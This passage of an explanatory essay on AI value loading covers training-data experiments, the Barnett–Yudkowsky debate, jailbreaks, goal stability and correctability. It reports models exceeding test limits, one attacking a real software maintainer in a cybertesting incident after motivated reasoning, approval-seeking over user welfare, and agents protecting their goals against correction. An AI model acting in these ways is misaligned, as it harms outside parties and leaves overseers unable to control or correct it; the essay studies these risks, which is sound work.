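| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions they did not cover. The evidence that bad documents do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for good behaviour, and the extra bad documents merely removed that preference. The bad documents made no difference on the held-back questions.

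Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model pretrained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. All these scores come from choices between two written options, which are more direct evidence of what a model predicts an AI assistant would do than of what the model itself would do with real power.

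Earlier work cited in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was far more robust.

A more demanding test gave less encouraging results. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was always the most profitable one. When the charter and profit later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of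 the time. Both models had the same fine-tuning examples, so the documents determined how each model interpreted them, as a prior should.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in ordinary conversation.

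To some extent, this is how a learner ought to behave, since the ambiguous examples gave no evidence about which motive was right and the 164 clear ones all favoured profit. But it is a problem for anyone relying on the prior to make up for mistakes in later training, because human feedback may well be wrong in 2% of cases. The charter was also invented, and appeared only late in the model's training. Ideas about honesty or cruelty appear throughout human writing and might be harder to dislodge.

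The documents were not a good substitute for examples either. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the model on choices that involved only five of the seven rules, it followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them.

### More reinforcement learning

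*What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an online introduction to AI alignment, suggests that current language models are mostly nice partly because they start out from human reasoning. It adds that this human-like prior might matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

The reason is close to Wentworth's worry about data that are too good. Suppose people score an AI's answers for honesty. An AI that says what it believes will lose points whenever the scorers are mistaken. Saying what the scorers believe avoids that loss and is about as simple a rule, so with enough training the AI should learn to do that instead. The post works this out for an AI whose values start with no human-like prior, so the argument does not apply directly to language models. For them, it indicates which way training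 pushes, but not how far.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving bad advice. A reward score contains much less information than a written example, yet the model became broadly misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or a similar character. Reinforcement learning brought out a character that pretraining had supplied, rather than wearing the prior away. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify".

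Baines and colleagues found that the prior lost much of its influence under reinforcement learning. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous choices. After reinforcement learning, the model usually chose profit. The scores never favoured profit over the charter, so a prior for the charter should have survived. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the most profitable one anyway.

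## From knowing human values to acting on them

The Gemma model that quoted the charter and then picked the most profitable crew had the knowledge it needed, but developers still have to get such a system to act on what it knows. People who have worked on this problem for years disagree about whether it was always the hard part and how much of it language models have already solved.

### Barnett's argument

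In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He separated three tasks that are easy to confuse. An AI *understands* human values if the knowledge is somewhere inside it. People have *specified* those values if they can consult a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI *cares* about the values if it tries to bring about outcomes the function scores highly. An AI could understand human values without giving people such a function, because it might lie or say nothing when they asked it a question.

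Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a very capable AI to have trouble understanding human values, but his claim was about specifying them. In a 2017 talk, Soares had used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares thought this was fairly realistic for fiction about AI, and the first fault he identified was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In an earlier report, Soares had warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might not match its makers' intentions well.

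By 2023, GPT-4 could answer sensibly when asked whether it was acceptable to flood a room to fill a cauldron. When people gave it instructions, it usually did what they meant. Barnett concluded that specifying human values was easier than MIRI had suggested. On this view, human values are complex enough that a machine has to learn them, but their complexity is little evidence about whether alignment is hard.

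His standard was the judgment of an average person. He defended it by citing the Outcome Pump essay, in which Yudkowsky wrote that a finite description would cover "all the judgments you would make". The "you" is someone in a wheelchair outside a burning building who has no special moral insight, and GPT-4 would make most of the same judgments.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictive model from getting it into the AI's preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well need bearings, though bad ones are not the reason nobody has built it.

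Complexity still matters on this account, because nobody has a reliable way to shape an AI's preferences. An unreliable method is more likely to fail when it has to transfer a large, intricate structure than a single bit. Suppose, for illustration, that each bit has a 99.9% chance of arriving intact. All 8,000 bits of a 1,000-byte specification would then arrive intact only about once in 3,000 attempts.

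Barnett's side could use the same illustration to reply that if a model already contains the right concept, training may only have to transfer a pointer to it. A 21-bit pointer, the same length as the one that picked out the toxic persona in GPT-4o, would be transferred without error about 98% of the time. How much the complexity of human values adds to the difficulty therefore depends on whether training works by pointing to existing concepts, and on whether the concept it points to is good enough.

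Barnett complained that Yudkowsky had answered a claim Barnett never made. He was right about that, since most of the reply was about understanding and caring, while Barnett's argument was about the step between them. Other participants thought MIRI had at least got the order of events wrong by expecting machines to grasp human concepts only when they were nearly superintelligent. One of MIRI's defenders conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to be so good at language so early, but he did not think this removed a major part of the problem.

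### The genie that knows but doesn't care

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, popularised the slogan "The genie knows, but doesn't care", and the order of events is central to it. He was answering people who thought safety would be simple because an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and if an AI does understand, people can just tell it to be friendly.

Bensinger replied that programmers have to write the first version of the AI, which he called the seed, before there is any superintelligence to consult. Even if they told the seed to become friendly once it could understand what that meant, they would have to define "friendly" in code, using whatever signs of friendliness they could think of. The AI might later understand the word perfectly and still pursue those signs instead of friendliness itself.

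As Barnett pointed out, this genie does care about something. It follows its utility function exactly and ignores what the programmers meant by it, so the original mistake was in specifying the function. With language models, developers also now have a system that understands "friendly" quite well long before it is superintelligent, and they can use that understanding while they train it. A weaker form of Bensinger's worry remains, because developers still train with signs of good behaviour, such as raters' scores, and a model can learn to aim at those instead.

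### Phoning a friend

One participant in the 2023 discussion summed up Barnett's position as a very short program that asks GPT what is good. Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. If such a program worked well enough, nobody would need to write out human values in full.

A critic replied that the instruction "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Calling a moral philosopher instead would not solve it either.

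Barnett's supporters answered that a phone call would fail for reasons that don't apply to a language model. The person who picked up would be slower and less clever than a superintelligence, would know little about the decision, and could not advise on millions of decisions a day. A language model built into the system could have access to the same knowledge and keep up with it. One supporter compared this to calling a human who is as smart as you and plugged directly into your brain.

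These are good answers to the practical objections, but they don't explain why the system would treat the advice as its goal. It might consult the model only to predict how people will react. A powerful system that did aim for the model's approval might also find ways to get it without doing anything good. Retelling a dilemma from another point of view can change a model's verdict, so a system that could choose how to describe its plans could mislead the model. A short program can also point to other values just as easily, for example by asking GPT what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks is good.

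### Two meanings of "human values"

Some of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. Barnett meant the judgments ordinary people make now. Yudkowsky's long-term ideal, coherent extrapolated volition, depends on what people would want on reflection, and Barnett regarded it as an aspiration rather than the minimum for survival.

Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 answers English questions about values in English, and that no sane plan would put a prediction of how people talk about morality in charge of a galaxy. He would rather give an AI a disposition to accept correction than a model of moral conversation.

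Models predict everyday social norms accurately, which is strong evidence that they know human values in Barnett's sense. For values in the other sense, there is no set of correct answers to check a model against, and a model trained only on text from before 1800 could have passed Barnett's test at the time.

Barnett had a good reply available in Yudkowsky's own writing. Yudkowsky had explained elsewhere that he was not asking for perfect goals, and that he did not expect current methods to produce even an AI that didn't kill everyone. GPT-4 knows that killing everyone is bad. If this modest standard is the relevant one, nearly all the remaining difficulty lies in making the AI care, and neither the complexity of human values nor a model's ignorance of them is the main obstacle.

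### Goals that fit the same feedback

MIRI's defenders argue that an AI would not automatically care about human values just because it knew them, since false beliefs get an AI into trouble but bad preferences don't necessarily. One defender added that an AI with half of human abilities has reasons to acquire the rest, but one with half of human values has no similar reason to acquire the others.

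The commenter 1a3orn objected that developers decide what a model is penalized for during training. Suppose a model learns never to lie, without learning that lying to Nazis to protect someone is fine. Training will penalize it whenever that case comes up. As the model improves, its remaining mistakes become subtler, and so do the corrections.

The defender's example was an AI whose makers want it to fill the universe with diamonds. The AI actually wants to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, so feedback would never mark it down. Both sides seem right. Feedback can correct any mistake that shows up in graded behaviour, but it cannot distinguish between two motives that lead to the same behaviour.

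Value loading is therefore a kind of competition between goals that a model can already represent. A model trained on people's ratings might come to aim at human welfare, at the raters' approval, or at the literal score that the software records. Training tends to favour a goal that fits the feedback and is simple given what the model already knows. If W is welfare, A is approval and w is the model's knowledge of the world, a learner that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit has

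P(A | data) / P(W | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | W)] × 2^(K(W|w) − K(A|w)).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two complexities. If a pointer to welfare takes 40 bits and a pointer to approval takes 25, the prior favours approval by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000 to one. This ratio is the same whether human values would take a thousand bytes or a gigabyte to write out in full. Another participant in the 2023 discussion made the same point about progress in AI, arguing that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to point to, which helps only if it makes the right goal easier to point to *relative to the wrong ones*.

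The complexity of human values matters again if the model's concept of welfare is incomplete. Training then has to supply the missing details as well as the pointer, which makes W longer. A concept such as the recorded score has fewer details for the model to miss. Nobody has measured these lengths for real goals in a real model, so the 40 and 25 bits are only an illustration.

### What the last 1% decides

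Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 cases, each with a choice between two replies. In 9,900 of them, raters prefer the reply that is best for the user. In the other 100, the user asks about a weak business plan, and raters prefer the flattering reply, but the honest one would save the user's money.

The learner expects the feedback to be wrong 1% of the time. For each of the 9,900 ordinary cases, both goals give the observed feedback a probability of 0.99, so these cases have no effect on the odds between them. For each of the other 100, approval gives the feedback a probability of 0.99 and welfare gives it 0.01. The odds therefore shift towards approval by a factor of 99, a hundred times over:

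99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁶⁶³.

Welfare would have to be 663 bits simpler than approval to make up for this. Welfare fits the data quite well, since the learner expected about 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases anyway, but it loses because approval explains the mistakes too. Even if welfare started with an advantage of 20 bits, or about a million to one, four flattering cases would overturn it.

The result depends on what the developers do with those 100 cases:

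| Treatment of the 100 cases | Goal that gains | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the flattering reply | Raters' approval | 663 bits |
| Leave the cases out | Neither | 0 bits |
| Reward the honest reply | Human welfare | 663 bits |

If developers leave the cases out, the prior determines which goal the AI learns, as it did with the happy people and the smiley faces. If they find the cases and reward honesty, welfare fits the feedback much better than the approval of ordinary raters does. But the approval of whoever checked the business plans fits all 10,000 cases as well as welfare does. The literal score fits all the feedback in every version, because the score is the feedback. It leads to different behaviour only once an AI can alter the record, and developers would not want to train on real examples of that.

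An AI that seeks approval would seem fine in 99% of ordinary conversations. But a more capable one can consider many plans and choose the one people will like best. If each plan independently has a 1% chance of pleasing people without helping them, the chance that at least one of a hundred plans does this is 63%, and for a thousand plans it is over 99.99%. If pleasing people is easier than helping them, such a plan may well be the one they like best.

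Real training is more complicated than this. A model could also learn the goal "serve the user's welfare, but flatter people about their business plans". If the exception takes 50 bits to describe, this goal is favored over plain welfare by 613 bits. It would be much less dangerous than a general desire for approval. Neural networks are also not literal Bayesian learners, but a little contrary feedback had a large effect in the shipping experiment too.

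The most worrying alternatives are goals like the one about pi. An AI with almost any long-term goal could work out that it should behave well during training and pursue the goal later, so all such goals fit the feedback. They vastly outnumber good goals, but the chance of learning one also depends on how much weight the learner gives each of them. That weight might be very small, and nobody knows how much real training gives them in total.

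### Whether value loading is solved

In a 2025 essay on what could go wrong with AI, JD Pressman claimed that the value loading problem in Bostrom's 2014 book "has basically been solved". He meant the problem of getting an AI to internalise human values and act on them before it becomes superintelligent and resists correction. In 2014, it was hard to imagine how a machine could come to represent those values. Pressman argued that developers now had a reasonable way to get a machine to represent them, and to judge and act by them.

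A critic replied with what is known as the jailbreak argument. A jailbreak is a piece of text that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The argument has three steps:

1. Text alone can put any current language model into an unaligned mode.
2. A system that text alone can put into an unaligned mode has not internalised its values.
3. So language models have not internalised human values, and value loading is not solved.

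The critic granted that current models have a weak preference for human values and usually act on it.

The second step is too strong. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because somebody forged the chart may still care about the patient. Some jailbreaks similarly mislead a model about who is asking or why, which is evidence of gullibility more than of missing values. But others get the model to play a different character without giving it any false beliefs that would excuse what it does. If a few paragraphs of text could do this to the nurse, we would doubt that she held her values very deeply. Attackers can also try millions of times, and whatever works on one copy of a model will probably work on all the others.

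Pressman conceded that "solved" was probably an overstatement, which he attributed to frustration with people who claimed there had been almost no progress. He also said he should have written "generalize" instead of "internalize". He thought a good description of human values is useful even if the system that provides it can be talked into anything, because developers could use it to steer or check another system. He compared a language model to a person's subconscious, which might also say terrible things if someone could question it directly, without the rest of the mind to hold it back. He expected jailbreaks to become rarer as developers built the missing parts. He did not think loading values would be enough to solve alignment.

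Pressman's revised claim is much closer to Barnett's point about specification than to a claim that models care. Bostrom asked how to make an agent pursue a value as its *final* goal, and using a model that describes values to steer another system does not solve that problem. In the same essay, Pressman explained how a planner that searched hard enough could still get a kind model to take part in something unkind.

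Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the 2023 discussion, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty had always been getting *powerful* AIs to care *robustly*. Such an AI should have no other concern that could take over, should apply its values correctly in new situations, and should keep to them under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks without extra filters.

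### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

Researchers have since compared what models say about an act with what they do during a long task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The test allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked the maintainer of a real software project unrelated to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

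Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

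With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models.

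This looks like a genie that knows but doesn't care, though the model's reasoning during the task complicates that reading. Mythos 5 often claimed, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer might just as well have written. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks.

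If they are right, prediction and preference are harder to separate than the 2023 debate assumed. A model may use what it knows when asked directly, but reach a more convenient conclusion when that knowledge gets in the way of its task, as people also do. Training may have made welfare the stronger goal in conversations and task completion the stronger goal in long, difficult work. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something similar, but their evidence is indirect because they could not examine how Anthropic trained the model.

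They also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, to see how often each would try to attack an outsider and why it otherwise held back:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
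| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same goals might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the harm or the limits of the task, which is what we hope to see from a model that cares.

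We would also expect it from a model that realised somebody was testing its values. The newer Claude models raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. In a separate simulation of a similar incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the result doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real situation for a simulation.

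All these experiments concern computer security and were run with safeguards off. They also rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Even so, they show that a correct moral judgment in an interview is poor evidence of what a model will do during a hard task.

A model trained on written principles can explain a principle correctly, and apply it to a case someone describes, but still not follow it when it gets in the way of a task, as happened with the shipping model and its charter. Developers would learn more by giving the model long, difficult work in which following the principle makes the task harder, with nothing to suggest that it is a test. Even a perfect result would apply only to the kinds of work the developers had thought to include.

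### When low risk depends on limited ability

Developers also have to judge whether a model with imperfect values is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, partly because the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities and severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. The limitations it listed included the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

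METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses the company's case without new tests of the models. The review doesn't show that the models had bad values, but the three outside reviewers would not base their confidence that the risk was low on the models having good ones.

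A conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability needs rechecking whenever that ability improves. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the same generation of models could speed up AI research. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data this time. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

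## Whether stable and correctable goals matter more than complex ones

An AI could learn human values perfectly and act on them for a year, then lose them in further training or while rewriting its own code. Developers therefore have to recheck a model's values whenever the model changes. The stability argument is that accurate values are of little use unless they last, so their complexity matters less than whether the AI keeps them.

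### How small changes add up

Suppose an AI starts with exactly the right values and has a 99% chance of keeping them each time it revises itself. Its chance of still having them after 100 revisions is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. After 1,000 revisions it is about 1 in 23,000. For a 90% chance of keeping them through 100 revisions, each revision would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

But lasting values are good only if they were right to begin with:

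| | Values stay the same | Values change |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | The AI goes on doing what people want | The AI starts well and may go wrong later |
| Wrong at the start | The mistake becomes permanent | The mistake may shrink or grow |

A paperclip maximiser whose goal never changed would be perfectly stable. If an AI with nearly the right values were equally stable and could not be corrected, it would keep its remaining error, even one its makers could otherwise have fixed easily.

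The 37% figure also depends on nobody ever correcting the AI's values. Suppose that whenever the AI has the wrong values, people have a 20% chance of correcting them at each revision. In the long run, the AI would have the right values about 95% of the time (0.2/0.21), even if it started with the wrong ones. A perfectly stable AI with a 70% chance of starting with the right values would stay at 70%. With these invented numbers, correction does more good than stability. But correction works only if people recognise the wrong values, the AI lets them make the change, and it does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

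### Why an agent might protect its goals

An AI may well not let people correct its goals. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. He calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, since an agent that learns something new will often want to change its plans.

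Bostrom considers this reason even more fundamental than self-preservation for software. If an AI's goal is to cure malaria, deleting it does little harm to that goal when an exact copy is already running, but a great deal of harm if the copy has a different goal.

Bostrom credits the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it because not filing would interfere with other things they want.

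An agent may sometimes have reason to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might change its goals because others care what they are, or because one of its own goals is to become more compassionate. It might also delete a part of its goals that takes a lot of storage and almost never affects a decision. This last case could be a problem for loading a long list of human values into an AI, because some of them may matter only in very rare situations.

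Goal-content integrity, an agent's tendency to protect its current goals from change, helps people if the AI already has good values and hurts them if it doesn't. This tendency gives an agent a motive to preserve its goals, but not the ability to do so. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought keeping a well-specified goal fixed through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory, but in 2015 Armstrong still described keeping an agent's values stable as a hard problem.

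Competition could make it harder to keep goals stable. An AI that checks every successor carefully may fall behind one that builds successors recklessly, with little regard for their goals. The careful AI could compete now and pursue its own values later, but only if those values survive the competition.

### Drift in language-model agents

Current language models can drift from a goal even when no one has modified the model. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal at the start of a simulated stock-trading job and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text.

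Those models are now old, and the goals came from instructions, so a new conversation would restore the goals. Changes made by training last longer. In the shipping experiment, training on a few contrary examples made the model stop following its charter, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

### Which values survive

Goertzel (2002), who was then building an AI system called Novamente, proposed that abstract values would survive self-modification better than specific ones. He thought minds naturally organise themselves so that their most general ideas control the more specific ones.

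Goertzel divided the values he wanted an AI to have into Easy and Hard. The Easy ones, such as creating new patterns and preserving a diversity of old ones, have mathematical definitions that a programmer could build in. The Hard ones involve life and happiness, which a young AI could not recognise and would have to learn about from its teachers. He expected the Easy values to last longest, the Hard ones to have "at least a prayer of survival", and narrow rules such as "be good to humans" to be the least likely to last.

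Goertzel was criticizing Yudkowsky, who at the time wanted to put friendliness to humans at the top of an AI's goals and derive everything else from it. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would revise itself in ways that made it friendlier. Goertzel replied that abstract goals belonged above concrete ones, so self-modification would sooner or later overturn a system with a concrete goal at the top. He admitted that nobody had a theory good enough to settle who was right, and called the outcome "anybody's guess".

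If Goertzel was right, human values are at a disadvantage, because the goals most likely to last are the ones that don't involve people. For example, an AI could endlessly create new patterns in a universe with no people in it. Goertzel himself warned that a system might become superhuman at mathematics or astronomy without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy.

*Value systematization*, by Richard Ngo, describes one way this could happen. An agent systematises its values when it starts to treat them as special cases of simpler, broader ones, as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, which starts from ordinary moral intuitions and replaces most of them with a single aim. The preference for simpler values competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to keep the values one already has.

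An AI might start with a mixture of values that its training rewarded, and behave acceptably because most of them were harmless. If it wanted emotional connections with people and also wanted to appear trustworthy, it might come to see both as ways of gaining influence over them. Curiosity and a liking for new tools might turn into a desire for power. But human morality and a habit of cooperating with other AIs might instead combine into benevolence towards everyone.

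The AI's behaviour need not change at first, because being honest and helpful is also a good way to gain influence. Ngo compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

He also gives reasons to doubt the extreme version, in which an AI ends up wanting only some microscopic shape. The AI's earlier self would find that goal alien and might resist it. How simple a goal is also depends on the concepts an AI already has, so "human flourishing" may be nearly as simple as "power" to a system that understands people. Training may also erase a goal that hardly ever affects behaviour, which would make it harder for an AI to secretly save a bad goal for later.

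When Ngo wrote, there were no clear examples of AIs systematising their values. The closest parallel he had was "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to generalise after much more training. That is evidence that networks can find simpler rules, but it doesn't show whether they would simplify their values.

### Reasoning about final goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is more hopeful about an agent that revises its goals in search of coherence. He begins with a dilemma he finds in Hume. If an AI changes its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, then meeting that standard was already its real final goal. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. Yet people seem to learn what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to prefer company to money.

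Petersen answers that overall coherence can serve as the standard, because it is too formal to be a goal itself. Suppose an AI is told to maximise paperclips, but not whether staples count, or whether a paperclip too flimsy to hold paper does. It has to fill in these details by reasoning about how its beliefs and possible goals fit together. So for Petersen, learning a complex final goal means reasoning about final goals, and "this is where ethics can get a foothold".

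On this argument, a coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves. Because software can be copied and split, an AI planner will see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. It should then see no sharp line between itself and the designers whose purposes it inherited, or between those designers and everyone else. An AI that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very like ethics. It would conclude that its designers wanted *useful* paperclips, and that paperclips are useful only if there are people who have paper.

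I think Petersen's argument is weakest in its step back to the designers. He is right that an AI unsure what counts as a paperclip has a reason to ask why anyone wanted paperclips, but this does not give it a reason to adopt its designers' other goals. Soares's point about natural selection and contraceptives applies here too. Petersen gave only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical.

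He also made an exception for goals simple enough to specify in advance, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. An AI with that goal would have nothing to work out about what to pursue, so it would have no reason to think about ethics. On this argument, a complex goal is safer than a simple one, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

### Agents that steer their own learning

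An agent that is still learning its values already has some, and they can affect what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that such an agent might try to get the answers it prefers by questioning people when they are tired, choosing whom to ask, or asking leading questions. He calls this motivated value selection.

In his main example, which is deliberately absurd, an agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are each 50% likely to be the only good thing. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmer which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 1.

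| | Expected score if it asks | Expected score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It judges each result by the values it will then have | 2 | 1.5 |
| It judges each result by its present, divided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It already knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

The first agent asks. If the answer is "cake" it scores 1, and if the answer is "death" it scores 3, for an average of 2. The second agent's formula is faulty because it still gives each theory only half weight when it considers what it will do after hearing the answer, so learning looks like a waste. Armstrong notes that the error is obvious in this example but easy to make without realising it.

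The third agent has the correct formula but still doesn't ask, because it can foresee that the answer will leave it with one cake. If it stays ignorant, it can count three deaths as half good, which it rates higher. If killing were the harder option, the same agent would have a strong incentive to ask.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics:

E[P(u is right) after action a] = P(u is right) now,

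for every utility function u and every action a. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must already believe "cake", so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. The rule also has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Otherwise an agent that expected to hear "the right option is whichever is harder" could still have a reason to avoid the conversation, even though that sentence favours neither cake nor death.

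This solves the problem for agents that assign explicit probabilities to utility functions, but Armstrong acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build general agents of that kind. It also only stops the agent from biasing the process by which it learns values, so the agent will still learn bad values if the programmer's answers are bad.

### Goals that point to what people want

Armstrong's agent has an indirect goal, one that refers to something the agent has to find out. The best-known indirect goal is coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his decision, but in another sense he wanted box B. Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this second sense Fred's volition.

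In the two-box example, what Fred says differs from what he wants because he lacks one fact. Yudkowsky extends the idea to all of humanity and to every way in which people fall short of their own ideals. An AI would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had matured together into the people we hope to become. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

He names three things that should make the AI more cautious. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. "Muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today. All three should weaken a "do this" wish faster than a "don't do that" wish. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the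 AI shouldn't push cheesecake on anyone, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

The idea is short because it leaves out the procedure, which Yudkowsky describes only as "something complicated". Someone has to decide how to extrapolate Fred, and the result may depend on whether he first learns more facts or first becomes kinder. The result would also be hard to check, since today's Fred may find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky considered choosing such a goal harder than keeping a goal fixed, but easier than designing an AI around a fixed goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity.

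### Deference and what happens when learning ends

Indirect goals seem to make an AI correctable without a separate goal of accepting correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that knows its estimate of what a person wants may be wrong. Such a robot can have a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence about what they want.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, and its owner switches it off only when the action would be bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it leaves its off switch alone.

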